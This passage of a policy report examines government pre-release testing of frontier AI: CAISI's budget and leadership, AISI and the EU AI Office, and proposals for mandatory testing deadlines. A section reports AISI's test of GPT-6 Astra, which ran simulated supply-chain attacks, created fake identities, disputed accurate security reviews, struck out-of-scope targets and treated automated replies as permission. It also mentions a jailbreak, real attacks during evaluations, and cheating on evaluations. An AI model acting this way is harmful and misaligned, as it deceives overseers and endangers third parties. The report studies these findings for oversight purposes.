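A developer can therefore lose time before a test starts, during the test, and between the test and an official decision. More staff would shorten the wait before a test, and could shorten the test itself or make it more thorough in the same time. The wait for a decision depends on who has the power to decide and whether they have agreed beforehand what result would justify a delay. A published threshold would help more here than more testers. OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step while it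 worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

These cases also show how much pressure the government can apply without a licensing law. The June order gives it no power to stop a release, but the government used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to a request about two weeks later. In September the White House went further and asked both companies to let American authorities test new models before Britain's AISI did. A developer that treats the 30-day review as optional still has to consider what officials could do outside it.

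### Who runs the centre and who sees its findings

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him four days into the job, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement, Fall, resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is acting director.

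Burns's removal makes Kratsios's plan for tours of duty harder to carry out. Most of the people best qualified to test frontier models work, or recently worked, for the companies that build them. If a recruit can lose the job within a week because of where they used to work, others will be less willing to leave well-paid posts for a government one.

At about the same time, the government made less of the centre's work public. In May the Commerce Department took down the announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. The centre kept testing models, but only the government and the developers could see the results. The framework was finished by early August, when publication might have resumed. Members of Congress began asking that month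 why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research.

Without the reports, outsiders can hardly judge whether the centre is doing good work. Developers' own reports are a poor substitute. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. AISI's larger staff may have found more, but CAISI may also have passed on findings that the companies could not publish.

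In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The evidence for this reporting line comes from anonymous accounts, though the two stories support each other.

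A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The events of June partly support this, since CAISI had tested Anthropic's model and then had little say in what happened to it. Supporters of the change also hope it will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Officials might also exaggerate a danger in a model from a company the White House dislikes. Without published reports, outsiders would struggle to notice either.

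Because Congress funds CAISI, the centre does not have to please developers. That funding does not protect it from the administration, which replaced the centre's director and stopped its reports without changing its budget. With a larger appropriation, CAISI would still depend on the administration unless Congress also gave it some independence by law, for instance by requiring it to publish.

### How much money would be enough

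H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre by statute, so a later administration could not simply abolish it. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

| Proposal | Amount per year | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Committee approved it in June 2026 |
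| Administration's budget request for 2027 | $28 million | Congress had not passed the spending bill by mid-November |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | $100 million | Sponsors pursued parts of it as separate bills |
| Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | He withdrew it in committee |

The bill that supporters describe as strengthening the centre would thus authorise less than the Trump administration requested. NIST planned to spend the $28 million on testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and on analysing leading Chinese models. The request stands out because the same budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

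The $20 million would be a third more than the centre's $15 million this year, which includes the loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would let CAISI do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The money could still shorten waits considerably if it went to testers, because waits fall steeply when a busy team gets even modest spare capacity, as the worked example showed. But a centre that has to choose between shorter waits and deeper tests would use up $20 million quickly.

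Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. Accounts differ on why his $100 million amendment failed. In committee he said that nobody could yet know the right amount and that the answer would be clearer by the time the bill reached the House floor. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that a procedural rule barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. These explanations may both be true. Transformer also reports that the rule stopped funding amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but Roll Call and FedScoop both say that Obernolte offered one and withdrew it. Brian Babin, chairman of the committee that considered the bill, supported more money but wanted to avoid an authorisation that would "undermine future progress on the bill".

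The $100 million figure would put the centre's budget slightly above AISI's. No published estimate shows how many evaluations this would pay for or how thorough they would be. A better case for a specific sum would start from the number of models expected each year and the staff and computing needed for a full assessment of each, then add spare capacity for weeks when several models arrive together.

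Support for some increase is broad. Kratsios told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have backed the $100 million amendment. OpenAI has also called for a stronger CAISI. It may be sincere, but a company that has to deal with the government anyway would probably rather deal with a technical office it knows than with a shifting group of White House officials.

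Obernolte cited July's disclosure that OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, as evidence that the centre's work was urgent. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said in November that private evaluators lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Testers without clearances could not use the part of the federal benchmark that is classified.

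The main objection to more review is that it would slow releases. Sacks and other White House advisers have warned that an overzealous testing process could hold back deployment and innovation, whichever agency ran it. OpenAI similarly complained that restricted access to GPT-5.6 kept useful tools from developers, businesses and cybersecurity defenders.

This is a fair objection to long or open-ended reviews, but a weak one to hiring testers. If officials are going to ask for a review anyway, having few staff means a longer delay or a shorter test. Sacks could reply that with more testers, officials would examine more models for more risks and find more reasons to delay. That could well happen. Whether it would be good or bad depends on whether the problems they found were serious, and the public cannot judge that while the findings are secret.

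Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asks what government testing is for when the administration is encouraging the largest developers to police themselves and hire outside evaluators. The centre's most distinctive contributions would be classified knowledge and test results that a developer cannot suppress. At present it can offer the public only the benefit of its classified knowledge, and only indirectly.

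### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. Many of them promised to act on AI, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any new law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on frontier models that she wrote with Obernolte.

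None of this has yet brought the centre more money. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October, but the Senate's draft of the spending bill that covers NIST, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still awaiting committee debate on 12 November. The full House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 9363. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

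The new Congress may also give the work to another agency. On 10 November Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced a bill that would make federal review compulsory for the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would hand their models to the NSA.

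## Britain and the European Union: a larger budget and a legal right of access

Britain funds a much larger testing institute than the United States does, but the British institute, AISI, has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. The European Union has had that power since August 2026 but has only a few dozen people to use it.

### Money, people and computers

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as a research organisation, which is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, says the government granted AISI £240 million in 2025. That would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year, so the two figures probably describe the same money.

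£66 million is about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is 5.9 times CAISI's 2026 budget including its loan, and 8.9 times the budget without it.

Neither ratio includes computing. AISI has priority access to public supercomputing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Developers normally run their closed models on their own servers, so this computing probably helps AISI more with its research and with testing open-weight models, which anyone can download, than with testing closed models.

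AISI hires from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. After Collin Burns's removal from CAISI, someone leaving a developer for public service has good reason to think AISI is a safer choice than CAISI.

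The government promised AISI an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not specify the period. If the money covers three years, AISI's yearly budget will rise by about 60%, to £106 million. The same package includes a biosecurity laboratory, for which OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits to use their models. None of the credits will go to AISI, but they give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models AISI tests.

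### What the capacity bought with GPT-6 Astra

AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by spring 2026, according to DSIT, its parent department. CAISI, which is much smaller, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. The counts aren't directly comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations, but AISI's larger budget has not led to a proportional increase in the number of models tested. The extra money pays for research and for tests that take longer to design.

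One of these tests followed a series of accidents in the summer of 2026, when AI systems from several developers attacked real organisations during cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release to see whether it would do the same. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a set-up in which other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real computer. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

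According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

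The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, which would fit the figures, Astra would have attacked in 14 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3, a gap that would be hard to explain by chance. The absence of attacks by GPT-5.5 would be weaker evidence, because a model that attacks in 6% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 48 without an attack.

The transcripts also showed AISI's staff behaviour that a count of attacks would have missed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This would matter to a company that relies on an agent to ask before doing something risky.

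AISI considers the test's main weakness to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model might hold back when it suspects a test, or act more freely when it thinks nobody can be hurt. After reading the transcripts and comparing them with the earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that such attacks were possible outside a simulation. It also warned that tests modelled on past incidents will not find new kinds of failure, and nobody yet knows how to find those reliably.

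It is unclear whether OpenAI changed anything in Astra because of these results, which AISI published 25 days after the release. AISI's effect on GPT-5.5 is clearer. The six-hour jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks, and OpenAI responded with several updates to its safeguards, according to The Decoder.

A larger budget would not have let AISI carry out the retest it missed on GPT-5.5 or finish its agentic tests on Astra. More money can pay for more testers, but only the developer can provide the final version of a model or allow more days for testing.

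The AI Security Institute (AISI) can still make better use of the testing days it gets. In 2026 it published a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough and keeps going where uncertainty is high. AISI also found that agents' measured capability changes when evaluators raise the limit on how much computing the agents can use, and it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Smaller evaluators can use these findings without paying for the research.

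This kind of testing also needs money for security. AISI had its own accident that summer, when AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack. By October AISI had tightened the security of its evaluations, but it still had more work to do.

### Second in line

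Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. American testers had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

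Later that month, the White House reportedly asked that US authorities test new models before AISI did. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This might explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had not confirmed its reasons.

The official argued that the United States should secure its own systems before its partners receive a model. That is reasonable up to a point. A model that can find unknown software flaws gives its holders an advantage over everyone who has yet to fix them, and AISI's accident showed that a tester can lose control of a model. But according to Transformer, AISI has found weaknesses that other agencies missed. Delaying its access also delays fixes that would protect Americans.

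The White House decided the order in which testers get access to a model, and AISI could not have moved up by spending more. Because AISI goes second, it has less time to test when the release date is fixed.

Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model 40 days before launch. If both governments start at once, each has up to 40 days. If the American review takes 30 days and AISI starts afterwards, AISI has 10. If trusted partners also get the model as soon as the 30-day federal window closes, AISI can't finish any testing before outsiders are using it. *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (R&D World, 2026) reports that the window's maximum length was cut from 90 days. A 90-day review would have left AISI with no time before most launches.

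More British staff would recover only some of the loss. With four times as many people and enough access to the model, AISI might fit 40 days of separate, repeatable tests into 10. It could not speed up a long agentic task this way, because each step depends on the one before, and it would have little time to retest after a fix. However, the second tester gets a version closer to the one customers will use, which is an advantage if the developer has already fixed what the first tester found.

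The two governments could avoid the problem by testing together, as they did before the releases of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2026 they also published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that neither government controls access to.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request that AI developers not share models. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. If the report is right, developers may again share models with AISI early, but nothing obliges them to. The extra £120 million that the British government announced less than two weeks later does not create such an obligation.

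### The EU's legal right of access

In the European Union, the law governs access to AI models. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce their risks to society. These duties began in 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

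The Commission's AI Office does this work. It can demand information and access to a model. If it has serious grounds to suspect a risk to society, it can also order the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, several times AISI's yearly budget.

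The office first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Some requests concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations, and the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can then evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission does not appear to have evaluated one yet.

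This procedure suits models already on the market better than models about to launch. The office has to write a request, give the company a deadline and judge the reply, which can take longer than an outside evaluator's whole testing window. The law also does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before release. The threat of fines could still improve testing indirectly, if developers give independent evaluators more time in order to have better answers for the office.

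### Who would do the testing in Brussels

Estimates of the office's staff vary because they count different groups.

| Group | Staff |
|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | More than 140 |
| Compliance and safety units together | 71 |
| Safety unit alone | 36 to just over 40 |
| Recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | At least 160 |

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the lowest figure for the safety unit. The highest comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who told the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By either figure, AISI has more than twice as many technical staff as the unit.

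Pour Demain, a policy organisation that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate, made the recommendation of 160, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the compliance and safety units during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If it filled them all and nobody left, the two units would have about 110 people, many of whom would handle legal compliance instead of testing.

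Hiring has been slow. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article, attributes much of the delay to rigid EU pay scales, which compete poorly with AI industry salaries. The office has still attracted some specialists, including researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

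Outside experts could relieve part of the shortage. A 60-member scientific panel, whose remit includes evaluation methods and the risks of general-purpose models, began two-year terms in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. Its members can help decide what to test and how, but the office would still need people to negotiate access, run or supervise the tests, and defend the results if a company challenged a fine.

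With so few staff, the office has to choose its cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped organise an open letter on enforcement, wants it to act early and concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns against devoting all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control just because they are in the headlines. Any case against an American company may also cause a political dispute. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened a "very big price".

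Even a well-staffed AI Office might not have been able to test Mythos 5.1. The AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, and Anthropic had offered the model only to American organisations. A developer that wants to avoid a European evaluation can launch elsewhere first, but it gives up European sales in the meantime.

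## Proposals for mandatory testing with a deadline

A developer can still launch a frontier model in the United States, Britain or the European Union without first letting a government test it. Four proposals from 2026 would change this in the United States, and three come from companies whose models would be tested.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, asked Congress to make testing by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would require developers to engage independent evaluators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. In August, Sexton's *Check Before Launch*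 (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, called for a review that a model would have to pass before release. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would also limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI.

| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Third Way, August | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | CAISI or licensed private assessors | Government agencies or third parties they license |
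| Who pays | Congress | Government or a pooled fund | Congress for CAISI, developers for private assessors | No source in press reports |
| Time for testing | A legal deadline of unstated length | No deadline, but too little time is a violation | No length given, but decisions must be "time-bound" | No testing deadline in press reports |
| Power to block release | No | Yes, as an option | Yes | Yes |
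| If the test is unfinished | Developer may release | Agency may seek fines or a ban on further releases | Not addressed | No rule in press reports |

### Warnings and vetoes

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not stop the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that shares the paper's title, Khan (2026) argues that this makes the evaluation closer to advisory than mandatory. She finds the approach workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because a published warning doesn't prevent a release and a later lawsuit doesn't undo the harm. She also sees the appeal of a system in which no single official can censor a product.

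Anthropic's framework gives the government more power but makes that power harder to use. An agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own opinion of the risk. Under one option, the agency would also have to sue for any remedy instead of imposing it. In an emergency, the agency could get a temporary order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

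The framework would do less to block a model's release than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. Evaluators would review the risk report that each developer publishes at least every six months, so a developer might release a model between reviews. Apart from a fine, the usual penalty for a violation would be a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem, so the ban would mainly affect the next model.

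Its rule on time is still the most useful of the four for evaluators. If an evaluator did not have enough time or access for a sound assessment, the agency could treat that as a violation. SecureBio's four business days with GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious candidate for such a ruling. Evaluators would not have to give up a job to object to inadequate time or access.

The November essay goes further, calling for authorities to be able to block training and release when a model reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the big developers already test their models and use outside testers, and wants Anthropic to explain how the results would have consequences. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing development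 is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### When the deadline passes

If the deadline passes before a test is finished, default release lets the developer launch its model, while default hold makes it wait. OpenAI's paper chooses default release. If CAISI ran out of time for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, developers could deploy "without penalty". Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test, and least when CAISI was overloaded.

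Under OpenAI's plan, testing would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, and the paper doesn't specify who would decide when that point is reached. If Congress never funds the centre properly, the requirement may never take effect.

OpenAI also wants federal agencies to keep frontier models off their own systems unless the models have had a "recognized safety evaluation". A developer that sells to the government would then still have some reason to let CAISI finish its test, unless another evaluator's work also counted.

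The worked example of one busy team, with about 21 models a year and two-week tests, shows roughly how often a deadline would pass before testing was finished. Suppose the deadline is counted from the day a developer submits its model, and the team completes every test in order of arrival, even if the model has already gone on sale. The time from submission to the end of the test then averages 10 weeks and follows an exponential distribution, so the share of tests still unfinished after t weeks is e^(−t/10). Adding a second team would make this time much shorter.

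| Deadline | Unfinished with one team | Unfinished with two teams |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 65% | 16% |
| 60 days | 42% | 2% |
| 90 days | 28% | 0.3% |

These are the shares of models that default release would let developers launch before testing finished, and that default hold would make them keep back. A model that missed the 30-day deadline would need another 10 weeks on average with one team, and just over two weeks with two teams.

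### Who gains from a shortage of testers

If developers can release a model when the deadline passes without a finished test, those who would rather avoid testing benefit from every cut to CAISI's budget. They can also improve their chances of avoiding the test by submitting a model when many others are waiting. Officials who dislike the requirement benefit too, because they can make it ineffective by cutting the budget, without asking Congress to repeal it. A developer with a safe model may lose out, since it has no finished test to show customers.

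State laws might fill some of the gap, but OpenAI wants Congress to override those that cover the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI was ready, it would remove the state rules without a working replacement. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". States could then still act if the federal tester fell behind.

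If the tester is well staffed but models are still released by default at the deadline, most tests finish in time. The easiest way for a developer to escape one is to delay it past the deadline. A developer that expects a bad result can hand over the version without safeguards a week late, or answer technical questions slowly. Under OpenAI's plan, the most it could gain is a launch without a damaging report, because CAISI couldn't block the model anyway. Adding a veto to default release would make stalling more tempting, because stalling could then get a model released that the tester would have blocked.

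Under default hold, an understaffed tester is expensive for developers. If a week of delay costs $1 million, as in the worked example, and one team faces a 30-day deadline, about 13 or 14 models a year would overrun by an average of 10 weeks. That would cost developers roughly $135 million a year, several times the $20 million assumed for a second team. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to ask Congress for more testers, though they might also ask it to abolish the test.

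A company with a successful model on sale would gain from that shortage if a rival's better model were stuck waiting to be tested, as would anyone who wants AI to slow down for other reasons. Officials could stop a model without giving a reason by delaying its test, and a place near the front of the line would become a valuable favour.

When the tester is well staffed and the rule is default hold, few people gain much from delay. The main remaining problem is the tester's caution. The public would blame the tester for a disaster caused by a model it had cleared, but hardly anyone would notice the good a harmless model could have done during an extra month of testing. The tester might therefore keep finding reasons for one more experiment.

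One advantage of a default hold is that a shortage of testers hurts developers, who lose sales while their models wait, instead of exposing the public to untested models. Developers know exactly what a delay costs them and can afford to lobby, so they are much more likely than the public to get the shortage fixed.

### The case for a time limit

Companies and their customers need to know roughly when a model can launch. A time limit also stops a review from becoming an indefinite ban that nobody has to defend.

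Sexton's main example is the government's June order against Anthropic's Fable 5. He says it came after another company found a jailbreak and told officials who had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. The order did not follow from a systematic test or a finding that Fable was riskier than other models. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated a similar report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way.

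Slow regulators in other fields add to the worry. Sexton notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years, sometimes decades, to act. Amodei complains that a typical drug candidate spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline. He is more worried about overcautious regulators in fields that AI will speed up, such as medicine, than in AI itself, but an AI tester could become overcautious too.

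If a model could be released by default once a testing deadline passed, an official who wanted to delay it would have to produce a finding in time. This would give developers meaningful protection, but the events of June show its limits. A testing deadline would not have helped Anthropic, because Fable 5 was already available and the order was based on export controls. It might have helped OpenAI with GPT-5.6, but the company might not have wanted to insist on its legal right against an administration that had just taken a competitor's models offline.

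Developers need more than a deadline to protect them from political delay. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and would let developers challenge its remedies in court under a fast procedure. These rules would protect a company that officials disliked better than a deadline would, provided they also covered export controls and other powers outside the testing law.

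### The case against it

A legal time limit gives testers no more time for a model that turns out to be alarming than for an ordinary one. Testers who run short of time tend to drop the slow, agentic tests first, as AISI had to with Astra. As models become able to work alone for longer, testing that ability will also take longer, so a limit that looks generous when Congress writes it could be too short within a couple of years.

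The deadline may also lower the quality of tests that finish on time. Drug reviewers have worked under deadlines for much longer, and their record is the best evidence of how serious this problem is.

Releasing a dangerous model too early is also a worse mistake than holding a safe one for too long. The delay would lose weeks of sales and useful work, including work by people who defend computer systems, but the early release could help someone kill people. Khan makes a similar objection to OpenAI's rule, arguing that precaution normally means the product waits when a regulator is too busy.

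This objection is strongest for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall once people have downloaded them. A model that runs only on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw, as Anthropic showed in June. Congress could choose default hold for open-weight releases. It could consider default release for hosted models, as long as testing continued and someone had the power to order a withdrawal. A withdrawal would not help people already harmed, so the most dangerous hosted models might still need a hold.

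### Ways to improve the deadline

Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, or increasing CAISI's funding in line with the number of evaluations. In the worked example, an extension seems to work well for an occasional long test but poorly for a chronic shortage. Thirty extra days cut the share of unfinished tests from 16% to 2% with two teams, but only from 65% to 42% with one.

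The tester should have to state a reason for each extension. Retesting a dangerous capability after a fix is a good reason, but a shortage of staff is harder to judge. If the law accepts staff shortages without limit, a government can delay models by underfunding the tester, but if it never accepts them, models will be released by default at the deadline even when the tester lacked the staff to finish. A reasonable compromise would be to allow a single short extension for lack of staff and require a public report to Congress each time, so that lawmakers can see how often their own budget caused a delay.

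Developers would gain less from stalling if the testing period began only once the tester had everything it needed. The law could list the required items in advance, including the two versions of a model that SecureBio asks for. The period would pause for faults like the missing reasoning summaries that hampered AISI's work on Astra. Testers could abuse this rule by repeatedly asking for more, so the list would have to be fixed, and an independent party would have to settle disputes within days.

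Evaluators who already work inside the company would also lose less time at the start. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this voluntarily, but thezvi says evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised.

With a staged release, a developer could sell a model to a limited group while testers continued their work if testing ran past the deadline. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first. The developer would earn some money, and the defenders could fix weaknesses before attackers got the same tools. But someone would have to pick the group, which was Sam Altman's objection to the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Each new user is also a possible source of leaks or misuse.

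None of this covers a developer's internal use of a model. A company can still use a model awaiting release to write code and run experiments for the next one. To address this, the November essay proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day version that exempts safety research.

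The waiting period is a minimum, unlike OpenAI's deadline, which is a maximum. A company could obey both by selling a model as soon as CAISI's deadline passed while keeping it out of research on its successor. A minimum wait also doesn't guarantee that a model will be tested, since an understaffed tester could spend all 90 days on other models.

### Whether testing protects the companies already in front

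Some critics think large developers support mandatory testing because it would keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made this charge against the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei had plans for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it.

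The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. Anthropic's framework covers only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most start-ups are far below these thresholds. OpenAI likewise wants to limit CAISI's evaluations to the most capable systems and says the law should not lock in "today's industry structure".

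Exempting companies by size answers the criticism for small companies but not for one about to catch up with the leaders. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. The exemption also leaves a safety gap, because a small developer could build a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, but that would bring some small developers back under the rules.

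The choice of default also affects competition. An established company can keep selling its current model while the next one waits, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. A newcomer that spends $1 billion a year on research would spend about $190 million during a ten-week hold, with no new income. A well-staffed tester funded by Congress would therefore help competition more than a general promise to protect innovation, because it would keep waits short without charging newcomers a fee.

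An exemption also does not address who writes the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with frontier developers on ways to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, and to use measurements that the developers supply. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but warns that a neutral law could rest on standards the industry had shaped. She wants published methods, independent checks, and a public body with the final say on what the tests contain. She also thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the testing themselves, perhaps sooner and more independently than a new market of certified private assessors.

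Voluntary testing would avoid a legal barrier. In May, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) proposed that developers let CAISI test models with new capabilities under existing law, partly because this might prevent stricter requirements. A newcomer could decline the test but would still have no protection from the sort of order Anthropic received a month later.

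## Drug review in the United States: fees paid in exchange for time limits

American drug reviewers have worked under agreed time limits for more than thirty years, far longer than anyone has tested frontier models. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), companies pay fees for that review, and the FDA spends the money on reviewers. In return, the FDA commits to deciding most applications by a set date.

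Congress passed the Act because reviews were slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017), Congress wanted the FDA to hire more staff so that new drugs would reach patients and start earning money for companies sooner. Before the Act, the average review took 29 months and treatments for HIV/AIDS spent years waiting, according to a journal article by Yale University researchers that Hayes (2025) summarises in *Yale experts urge reforming*.

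### What companies pay

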